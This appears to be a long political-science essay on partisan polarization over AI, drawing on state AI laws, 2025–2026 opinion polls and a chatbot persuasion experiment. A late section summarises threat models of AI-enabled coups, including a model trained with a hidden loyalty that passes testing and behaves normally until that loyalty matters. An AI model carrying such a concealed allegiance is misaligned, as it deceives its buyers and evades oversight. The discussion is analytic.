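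### The first AI laws in American states

Canada and Britain have different party systems from the United States. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) look for agreement within American politics, in the AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined hearings, testimony and votes in four cases, which cover five bills because Illinois amended its law.

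| Bill | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the workings of tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required notice and consent when AI reviews videos of job interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Required reports on applicants' race where AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Some Republicans opposed |
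| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools, and set interim rules | Support from some Republicans |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of partisanship. One is how politicians define the problem. In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But when a debate turned to racial bias, legislators reverted to their parties' existing positions on race.

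The choice of policy tool can have the same effect. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal regulation of AI, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred lighter government oversight. The first Illinois bill only required employers to tell applicants about the AI and get their consent. The amendment required some employers to report data to the state, and a small group of Republicans voted against it even though it had no enforcement mechanism.

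Who takes part matters because legislators trust some witnesses more than others. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source of advice on AI, but both parties were equally willing to hear from academics about its ethical and social effects.

The last trigger is the policy field, or "subsystem", in which politicians place an issue. A field such as criminal justice or insurance already has its own interest groups, familiar arguments and preferred remedies, and an AI bill placed there can become part of the field's existing conflicts. Half of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% and 31% for self-driving cars.

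### Subsystem shopping

AI has uses in almost every field, so a bill's supporters have some choice about which subject to place it under. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It resembles the better-known practice of taking a dispute to whichever court, agency or legislature seems friendliest, except that supporters change the subject under discussion rather than the institution.

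The Idaho bill covered software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. Its first version required proof that the software was free from bias. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a defense lawyers' representative argued that cash bail was itself unfair and that the software might help replace it. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then dropped the bias requirement and focused on letting people see how the software worked.

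The supporters also moved the discussion away from criminal justice. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. This connected the bill to the broader question of how the government uses software to make decisions about citizens, and some of the skeptical legislators became interested. The bail industry also helped, through a trade association that was closely involved in drafting the bill. Companies that insure bail would lose business if courts released more people without it.

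Colorado's two bills show how the setting may affect whether an issue becomes partisan. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the 2021 insurance bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics took part. This was a familiar contest between business and its critics, and legislators voted with their parties. The 2022 facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so it didn't fit neatly into the usual argument about crime. Six academics supported it, and only the facial recognition company Clearview AI and a security industry group testified against it. Even the association of police chiefs favored a pause. Some of the legislators who had opposed the insurance bill most vocally voted for this one.

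It's hard to tell which trigger made the difference because the two Colorado bills differed in their witnesses, their field and the way supporters described the problem. They also differed in whom they restricted. A Republican who opposes rules for private insurers can consistently support limits on government surveillance, regardless of which field the bill's supporters choose. Idaho is better evidence for subsystem shopping because supporters changed their approach during the debate and opposition fell away afterwards, though they weakened the bill at the same time.

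The survey is also small. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, including about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups this small, the margin of error on a party gap is about 18 points, so a finding of no significant difference can't rule out a fairly large one.

Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only bills that became law, though states introduced nearly 150 AI bills in those years. A bill that died because the parties fought over it would not appear in the study, so the cases probably make agreement look more common than it was. This bias should be greatest where power was divided, because a bill there usually needs support from both parties. In Colorado, Democrats could pass the insurance bill alone, and the record shows the conflict over it.

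### Which conditions matter?

The three cases allow a rough test of several conditions that might keep an issue out of party conflict.

| Condition | Canada, early 2020 | Britain, 2008 | State AI laws, 2019–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little public attention | No | No | Yes |
| Parties split internally | No | No | In Colorado, 2022 |
| No costly remedy yet | No | Yes | Usually |
| Experts trusted by both sides | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
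| Electoral reason to agree | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| Leaders deliberately holding back | Possibly | Not clearly | In Idaho |

Low public attention can keep an issue out of party conflict, but it isn't necessary, since hardly any issue has ever received more attention than COVID-19 did in March 2020. Growing attention also doesn't always divide the parties. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release had made AI a major news story. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap.

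A party whose members are divided on an issue sends mixed cues, as both American parties once did on abortion and Republicans did on the HPV vaccine. This may slow partisan sorting, but only while neither side controls the party. Canada and Britain avoided party conflict without such divisions, because each party was united and the parties agreed with one another.

A remedy seems most likely to divide the parties when its burden falls on people or businesses that one party already represents. In 2020, Canadians accepted closed businesses and canceled gatherings, which were among the most burdensome measures a government had ever asked of them, and the burden fell on almost everyone. Vaccine mandates required very little of most people, but an unvaccinated person could lose a job, and those people had a party willing to speak for them. Britain's agreement held while the costs were distant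 or hidden in energy bills, and weakened when drivers and homeowners could see what they would have to pay. In Colorado, the bill that burdened insurers divided the parties, while the one that restricted police and schools did not fully divide them.

Stricter rules can also lead new groups to oppose them. *Ideological polarization during a pandemic* tracks how views of COVID-19 measures varied with people's place on the left-right scale. At first, people on the right stood out for calling the measures too extreme. From around the time of the strictest mask mandates, people in the center and on the center-right moved in the same direction, and the left became the group furthest from everyone else. Fatigue could explain this shift just as well as the mandates.

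All three cases had trusted experts, but experts alone can't hold a consensus together. Britain's Climate Change Committee was still giving advice when Badenoch promised to repeal the law that created it. In Canada, both sides could appeal to the chief public health officer, Theresa Tam. The House of Commons record shows that the Conservatives' February motion quoted her on the need to re-evaluate restrictions. Experts can tell politicians how dangerous a virus is, but by then the argument was about how much freedom to give up for a smaller danger.

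Electoral incentives explain the timing better. Cameron expected to gain votes by agreeing with Labour, and the British consensus held while agreement seemed to win votes. In both Canada and Britain, a smaller party on the right attacked the consensus before the Conservatives abandoned it. American politicians face a similar threat from primary challengers, as Robert Inglis found after proposing a carbon tax. It is plausible that a consensus between two large parties is fragile when someone outside it can win over one party's most committed supporters, but two national cases are too few to establish a rule.

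Deliberate restraint is the hardest condition to test, because a politician who says nothing may be holding back or may not care. Chaney's decision to drop the dispute over bias is one of the few visible examples. It worked, but the final law did less than he had first proposed.

### Agreement that nobody has tested

Parties may appear to agree on an issue only because no one has yet gained anything by fighting over it. Polls and votes can't easily distinguish this from real agreement, because they show the parties on the same side in either case. A better test is whether the agreement survives a decision with serious downsides, a change of government, or a chance for one party to win votes by breaking it.

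Britain's climate consensus passed all of these tests for a time. It survived the change of government in 2010 and the adoption of a much tougher target in 2019, and failed only after 17 years. American agreement on childhood vaccines lasted for decades before COVID-19 disrupted it. Even a real consensus can end, but these two lasted long enough to have a meaningful effect on laws and habits.

The agreement on early AI laws had not passed a comparable test. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of it was a "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties supported the same mild law for different reasons. Democrats may have seen notice and consent as a first step towards stronger rules, and Republicans as a way to avoid them. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, warned that a notice requirement could give employers cover to keep using biased systems. Two years later, a modest reporting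 requirement lost some Republican votes.

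## How far has opinion on AI already divided by party?

In June 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI. The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Among Republicans, 50% said they were more concerned than excited, as did 51% of Democrats (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

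This agreement was new. In 2023, the figures were 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats, and Republicans had been the more worried party since Pew first asked in 2021. Republicans then became less worried and Democrats more so. The 2025 result could therefore be a lasting agreement or just the point where the two trends crossed, with Democrats about to become the more worried party.

Trump's return to office explains at most part of this shift. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, but 15 of those points came by 2023, while Joe Biden was president. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause of the early rise.

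Pew repeated the question in June 2026 and found that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). That is almost the same as the year before, but McClain and Park compare age groups, not parties, so their article doesn't show whether the partisan gap changed.

Other questions from 2026 suggest that Democrats had become more negative about AI than Republicans. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 53% of Republicans had a favorable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one (Balara (2026), *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). These results can't be used to extend Pew's trend, because someone can like a technology and still worry about it.

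### Regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania provides better evidence of change because it asked the same questions twice in 2026. It surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, with 1,241 taking part both times. The figures below come from its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| View | Democrats, Feb–Mar | Democrats, Jun–Jul | Republicans, Feb–Mar | Republicans, Jun–Jul |
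|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% |
| AI will affect the country negatively over the next 10 years | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% |

The partisan gap on regulation was 24 points in the first survey and 22 in the second. Each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so this is no real change. Most people in both parties wanted more regulation, and few thought there was too much (8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans in the summer). But more Republicans than Democrats thought the government had done about the right amount (31% compared with 12%).

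This gap probably reflects older attitudes to regulation. In 2022, before AI became prominent in national politics, Democratic local officials and state legislators already supported regulating it more than their Republican counterparts did. This evidence covers officials rather than ordinary voters, but the difference between the parties was in the same direction.

Democrats and Republicans also differed most about AI's effects on subjects that already divided them. In the summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 16 points on jobs and 9 on privacy and children's safety online. In the earlier survey, 57% of each party expected AI to be good for medical research. If party leaders had led their voters to support or oppose AI in general, the gaps should have been more similar.

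Specific remedies can attract wide support too. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has campaigned for AI safeguards. About 80% of the national sample wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and support was strong among both Trump and Harris voters.

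### Trust in government and companies

People may want AI regulation without trusting the government to do it well. Pew asked about this trust in 2024, under Biden, and again between February 17 and 23, 2026, under Trump. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share who had little or no confidence in the government.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
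|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

Republicans were 16 points more skeptical than Democrats of the government in 2024, but Democrats were 13 points more skeptical than Republicans in 2026. A change in who was running the government easily explains this reversal. Worry about the federal deficit has likewise shifted between the parties when the presidency changed hands. A lasting dislike of regulation can't explain the reversal, because it would have kept Republicans the more skeptical party.

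In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States. The survey asked about trust in countries and the EU, so its percentages aren't comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that Democrats objected to the people in charge in the United States rather than to regulators in general.

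The two parties also diverged over companies. They were almost equally skeptical of them in 2024, but 12 points apart by 2026. This is harder to explain, because companies don't change hands after an election. One possible reason is that people had begun to associate the companies with Trump.

Figures on individual companies support this. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* describes the May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of America's most visible brands. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. (These are points on a reputation score, not percentage points, so the match with Pew's figures is a coincidence.) The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which had publicly clashed with the Trump administration, had a gap of only 1 point.

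The contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that people were responding partly to each company's relations with the president. If Republicans simply liked big business more than Democrats did, they should have rated Anthropic more highly as well. But the two companies differ in many other ways, including how many people use their products.

The same poll found that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Democrats were also more likely to expect AI to harm their career opportunities and wages (40% compared with 32%). Age can't explain much of that 8-point gap, although Axios points out that younger voters lean Democratic and worry more about entry-level jobs. If Gen Z's share of Democrats were 10 points higher than its share of Republicans, and Gen Z were 5 points more worried than everyone else, age would explain only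 half a point of the gap.

### What leaders said in 2026

Republican voters heard conflicting messages about AI. Toscano and Stone recount that Republican leaders in Congress twice failed to pass preemption, a measure that would stop states from regulating AI. Trump then asked his advisers, in a December 2025 executive order, to propose a national framework that would burden AI companies as little as possible. But Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had argued that AI works against ordinary workers and serves a rich and powerful elite, and Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee drafted a large AI bill of her own.

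By September 2026, even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump opposed this, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and attacked so-called doomers online. In *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Rothschild (2026) describes Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and other Republicans' views as more nuanced. Democrats stressed that the issue was urgent but had no common plan. In the midterm campaigns, politicians in both parties were also struggling with how unpopular data centers had become.

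Trump was sending a clear cue, but his party was divided and the Democrats had no agreed position. The Republican dissent may do less to prevent party conflict than it seems, since opposition from congressional Republicans barely reduced Trump's influence in Agadjanian's experiment.

But many Republican voters had not yet received Trump's cue, in Zaller's sense. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16, just as Trump was attacking the doomers. Asked whether Trump gave priority to innovation or safety, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to have no opinion of how he was handling AI policy (42% to 10%).

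Those who had received it did not necessarily agree. In the same poll, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said safety mattered more to them than innovation.

### The speed of AI development

A poll taken later that month, from September 24 to 28, found a wider gap on a different question. About three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The poll included 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans (AP-NORC, 2026), which gives the gap a margin of error of about 6 points. The difference of roughly 25 points is too large to be due to sampling error.

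Before Trump's September statements, the parties had seemed much closer on this subject. In a poll conducted from May 29 to June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The simplest reading is that Republicans followed Trump, because they appear to have moved towards his position, and much further than Democrats moved.

But YouGov and AP-NORC used different samples and different questions. The way a pollster treats undecided people can also change the result, though it can't explain the difference here. About one in twenty Republicans in the YouGov poll didn't choose an answer, compared with hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll. If those Republicans had chosen and split like the others, YouGov's Republican figure would have been closer to 70%, even further from AP-NORC's.

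Other differences between the two polls could still account for some of the change, and Trump had been pressing for faster development long before September. The polls are therefore weak evidence that his statements that month changed minds. Asking the same people the same question in August and October could have measured the effect much better. The Annenberg surveys had the right design, but the second one ended in July.

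In late September, the parties still agreed about human control of AI. About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties also agreed on protecting workers, but Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm.

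*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a similar tension in a Politico poll from the same month. In the poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

Trump may have persuaded Republicans that China was a reason not to slow down AI, but Republicans were already worried about China in the first weeks of COVID-19. A leader can connect a new issue to an existing worry without changing anyone's values.

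### Data centers and preemption

Republican voters did not follow President Trump on everything. He was pressing to expand AI, which depends on data centers, but between the two Annenberg surveys opposition to new data centers nearby rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Overall opposition grew by about the same amount among people who answered both surveys, so the rise didn't come from the surveys reaching different people.

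UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people about an AI data center in their community. Republicans opposed one by 52% to 18%. Trump's strongest supporters were the most receptive group but still opposed one by 42% to 25%. Loyalty to Trump may have softened their opposition.

Local effects are a likely reason. People who opposed a data center mentioned environmental damage, the use of natural resources, disruption, higher utility bills and distrust of the industry. Someone who expects a higher electricity bill has a reason to object regardless of what politicians say. These local effects also reach people in both parties.

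Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment to test whether Republican candidates could safely support preemption. They asked each participant about one candidate, randomly choosing the candidate's party and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Participants then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

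Supporting liability helped candidates with both parties' voters, but preemption divided Republicans. In the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, Republican-leaning voters turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in strongly Democratic states favored such candidates. Republicans in the safest Republican states were thus the least willing to accept their party leadership's position.

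People are poor judges of how they would vote. The experiment also tested how a policy affects opinions of a candidate, so it did not measure how party cues affect opinions of AI policy. Researchers could measure that by varying which party proposes the same AI bill, as Van Boven and colleagues did with climate policies.

### Which party owns the issue?

A party "owns" an issue when the public believes that party would handle it better. Neither party clearly owned AI in 2026. Rothschild reports that in a September New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, a lead within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead. They trailed by 32 points among voters under 30 and led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64.

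Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported a clear Democratic lead among registered voters. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* had also found a significant Democratic advantage in a September 16–20 survey of 1,074 likely voters. The table also includes the April Fox News poll and a March NBC News poll, whose results appear in Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It*.

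| Poll, 2026 | Democrats better | Republicans better | Chose neither party |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | 42% | 29% | 29% |

The last column varies so much mainly because the pollsters asked the question differently. In the NBC News poll, 33% said neither party was better and 24% said the two were about the same. A pollster who pushes people to choose will find more apparent support for both parties. The Republican pollster Bill McInturff, whose firm helped run the NBC poll, called the issue "up for grabs," according to The Greek Courier (2026).

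Quinnipiac's 13-point Democratic lead on AI may have little to do with AI. In the same poll, voters preferred Democratic control of the House by 12 points, so many people probably named the party they already supported. The New York Times/Siena result is harder to explain this way, because voters in that poll preferred Democrats on every other issue.

In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and about three in ten of each said neither party was. Among all adults, about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue.

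Questions that name politicians produce much wider gaps. In its first 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) notes that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. It is still very large, and presumably reflects feelings about Trump and Harris more than opinions about AI. Levendusky, who holds a post at Annenberg, said of the survey that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do."

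### Beliefs about jobs, and AI at work

Some links between politics and views of AI predate the arguments of 2026. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and who would lose from AI. The questions included whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive, and what it would do to prices. The study then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group people who gave similar patterns of answers.

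*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) identified four groups in a November 2023 survey. "Complementers" expected AI to help workers, "substituters" expected it to replace them, "skeptics" doubted that it would have the predicted effects, and "uncertains" didn't know. These beliefs predicted vote choice and the policies people wanted. People who saw AI as a threat preferred measures to delay job losses over measures to help workers adapt, such as retraining.

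Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. In their survey, beliefs about AI were already connected to party before Trump's second term. But substituters were more likely to support immigration restrictions, usually a Republican cause, as well as automation taxes and heavy AI regulation, which sound more like Democratic ones. Either party could therefore try to win these voters over.

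A single survey also can't show whether people's beliefs about AI shaped their politics or the reverse. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes Magistro's plan to repeat a shorter version of the survey four times over 18 months, with 2,000 people each time. The repeated surveys should show whether the connection between these beliefs and party becomes stronger as leaders take clearer positions.

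Use of AI at work also differs by party, but politics doesn't seem to be the reason. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup's surveys of American workers to compare how often Democrats and Republicans used AI in their jobs. In the second quarter of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans used it at least weekly. By the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans were frequent users.

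In the 2024 and 2025 data, 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans, and graduates are more likely to have jobs where AI is useful. Once Bloom and Makridis adjusted for education, the remaining gap in AI use between the parties was no longer statistically significant. When they also adjusted for occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more than comparable Democrats.

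Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans did not differ measurably in their fear of losing a job to AI. By early 2026, Democrats were 4.2 points more likely to think AI or other technology might eliminate their jobs, and education and occupation did not account for the difference. This suggests that beliefs about AI may be starting to divide by party, but the gap is small and has appeared in only one quarter.

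### Chatbots and political bias

Politicians also disagree about bias in AI systems. Trump has called AI "woke" and in July 2025 issued an order against such bias in systems the federal government uses. Some prominent Democrats have warned that AI repeats the racial and gender biases in its training data, and some left-wing organizers have urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effects of such accusations. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works well. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind about that view over three rounds of conversation.

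Beforehand, some people saw a blank screen, some read about a general bias that AI companies try to correct, and others read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest version of this last warning also linked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party, and showed Democrats a photograph of him with Trump and Republicans one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

Without a warning, the conversation with ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, so ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, which suggests motivated reasoning rather than a loss of interest.

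Republicans who saw no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, perhaps because they had heard Trump's complaints. But the warnings made people in both parties more suspicious, and the difference between the parties in how much the warnings reduced persuasion could easily be due to chance. A warning could make the same company seem like an ally of either party within a few minutes. In this respect, views of AI companies seemed as open to influence as views on the unfamiliar statements in Macy and colleagues' experiments.

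A party leader's disagreement did not weaken the messages in Tappin and colleagues' experiment, but ChatGPT's arguments lost more than a quarter of their persuasive effect when people suspected the chatbot of serving the other side, though most of the effect remained. Attacking the source of an argument may therefore weaken it more than opposing its conclusion does.

### Cues, older attitudes or the party in power?

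The best explanation for the partisan divisions over AI depends on the question. Older attitudes to regulation and business best explain why Democrats want more AI rules than Republicans do, since officials were similarly divided years before Trump's statements. Which party is in power best explains who trusts the government to write those rules, because the gap in trust reversed after the presidency changed hands.

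Cues from leaders most plausibly explain the new gaps over AI companies and the speed of development, because neither party's basic attitudes changed enough in two years to produce them. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has yet measured the same people's opinions before and after they heard a real leader's statement about AI. Democrats' growing distrust of companies could also be a response to the companies' actions.

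Opinions about AI are also still unsettled. People's answers in Annenberg's two surveys, about four months apart, had a correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others. Some of the instability comes from careless answers, but leaders still have plenty of room to influence people's opinions.

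A change of president would help to distinguish between the explanations. If a Democrat takes office in 2029, Democrats should again become the party with more confidence in the government's regulation of AI, while still wanting more regulation than Republicans do. The partisan gap in trust in AI companies is harder to predict. It should reverse if people are reacting to a company's closeness to the president, but it could persist if Republicans have by then come to see the companies as on their side.

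## Is AI-enabled power concentration like climate change and COVID-19?

Worry about AI-enabled power concentration depends on who seems to be in a position to take power. Like trust in the government to regulate AI, it could therefore shift from one party to the other when the presidency does. By contrast, Democrats remained more worried than Republicans about climate change and COVID-19 whoever was president.

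### How AI could concentrate power

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can leak an unlawful order or quietly fail to carry it out. A ruler who replaced them with obedient AI systems would escape that check.

This is one of three dangers that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to attempt a coup with such systems, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

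Another danger is a secret loyalty. Suppose a few engineers train a model to serve the head of their company while it appears to serve customers. An army buys the model, tests it and finds nothing wrong, because the model behaves normally until its loyalty matters. The third danger is exclusive access. A small group that had the strongest models to itself for a few months could use them to find weaknesses in other people's computer systems or to design weapons before anyone else could respond.

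AI could also make it much cheaper to watch a whole population. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in a country of about 16 million. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out that the US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and at huge scale (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). A leader with such a system might identify the organizers of a protest before it happened.

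Elected leaders could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances, as Davidson discusses with Wiblin (2025) in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. Party conflict seems most likely in this case, because there may be no single moment when everyone can see that someone has seized power. Each step might be legal, or at least arguably legal, and supporters would have voted for the leader taking it.

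### The three issues compared

| | Climate change | COVID-19 | AI-enabled power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public familiarity | Grew over decades | Almost universal within weeks | Low |
| Visible harm | Gradual | Sudden | Possibly none until late |
| Who bears the cost of remedies | Energy users, fossil fuel companies | Almost everyone, later mainly the unvaccinated | Mostly officials and AI companies |
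| Industry interests | Strong opposition from fossil fuel companies | Mixed | Divided |
| Who is accused | Companies and consumers | Mainly leaders who handled it badly | Leaders and companies that might take power |

AI-enabled power concentration is an emerging issue, as masks were in early 2020, because most people are unfamiliar with it. But the fear of concentrated power is old. Most Americans already have a view about which presidents and billionaires are dangerous, and they may apply it as soon as they hear of the issue.

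People would depend more on their leaders because the harm from AI-enabled power concentration would not be visible. During the pandemic, Republicans moved around less as deaths rose, so events had some influence on them whatever politicians said. An AI system's secret loyalty, by contrast, is useful only while it stays hidden, and the targets of surveillance rarely find out. Voters would have to rely on someone else's account of the evidence, and many would choose one from their own side.

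The remedies would place little direct burden on most voters, although Republicans in particular might worry about falling behind China. Dislike of the remedies is also less likely to push one party in a predictable direction than it was on climate change. Limits on government surveillance appeal to conservatives who distrust the government, and limits on AI companies appeal to progressives who distrust big business. Ideology is therefore a weaker guide to which party will worry more, so chance and who is in office could matter more.

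Industry's position is less predictable too. Fossil fuel companies shared an interest in opposing emissions limits. An AI company might want a military contract that a rival has refused, and might support limits on the government while resisting limits on itself.

### When the accused sends the cue

The most important difference is who is accused. People who warn about climate change blame an industry, or everyone who drives a car, while people who warn about AI-enabled power concentration may be describing the current president. The president can then tell supporters that the warning is just an attack by the other party, and is better placed than anyone to persuade them.

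COVID-19 was more like AI-enabled power concentration than climate change was, because criticism of the government's response was often criticism of Trump. But Trump could endorse masks and vaccines without admitting to any wrongdoing. A president accused of escaping the usual checks can't agree without admitting to wrongdoing. The president would be the most persuasive messenger to his or her supporters, but will therefore almost certainly never deliver the message. Other politicians in the party could, but they would probably have less influence.

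A Democratic president would have the same advantage. Suppose the president used AI to scan private messages for signs of political violence, and Republicans warned that the system could be used against ordinary conservatives. The White House could reply that only extremists had anything to fear, and many Democrats would probably believe it.

Some warnings don't implicate either party. For example, if inspectors found that a foreign government had planted a secret loyalty in an American military system, neither party would have an obvious reason to defend it. Warnings about a company's exclusive access to a model fall between these and warnings that implicate one party, and the partisan reaction might depend on how close the company is to the president.

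### Surveillance under Bush and Obama

Government surveillance is a useful precedent because pollsters asked about it under presidents of both parties. In January 2006, under George W. Bush, Americans had recently learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) was listening to terrorism suspects' phone calls and reading their emails without court approval. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, reports revealed that the agency was collecting millions of Americans' phone records. The table shows the share of each party who found each program acceptable, and the share who thought the government should be able to monitor everyone's email if that might prevent terrorism. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013), which took the 2006 results from an ABC News/Washington Post poll.

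| View | Democrats under Bush | Democrats under Obama | Republicans under Bush | Republicans under Obama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA program is acceptable (2006, 2013) | 37% | 64% | 75% | 52% |
| Government should be able to monitor everyone's email (2002, 2013) | 41% | 53% | 53% | 45% |

The parties swapped positions on both questions, while overall opinion changed little. Acceptance of the NSA programs rose from 51% to 56%, and support for monitoring email was 45% both times.

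The shift in partisan opinion on the NSA programs exaggerates the influence of party, because the programs were different. The Week's *Americans only care about spying when the other party does it* cites Juliet Lapidos of The New York Times, who pointed out that the Bush administration had not gone to court and the Obama administration had. A Democrat who cared about court approval could consistently reject the first program and accept the second. Court approval doesn't explain why Republicans became less accepting, though they may have been more troubled by the much larger number of people the second program affected.

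The email question avoids this problem because it had the same wording in both years. Democrats moved by 12 points and Republicans by 8, less than half as much as on the NSA programs. These shifts are probably a better guide to how much opinion depended on the president's party, but a rough one, because Pew's margin of error in 2013 was about 8 points for Democrats and 9 for Republicans, and the earlier survey took place less than a year after the September 11 attacks.

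Pew conducted the 2013 survey within days of the first news reports, and about half of respondents said they were not following the story on phone records closely. Some people may therefore have judged the program by who was running it, before hearing any politician defend or attack it.

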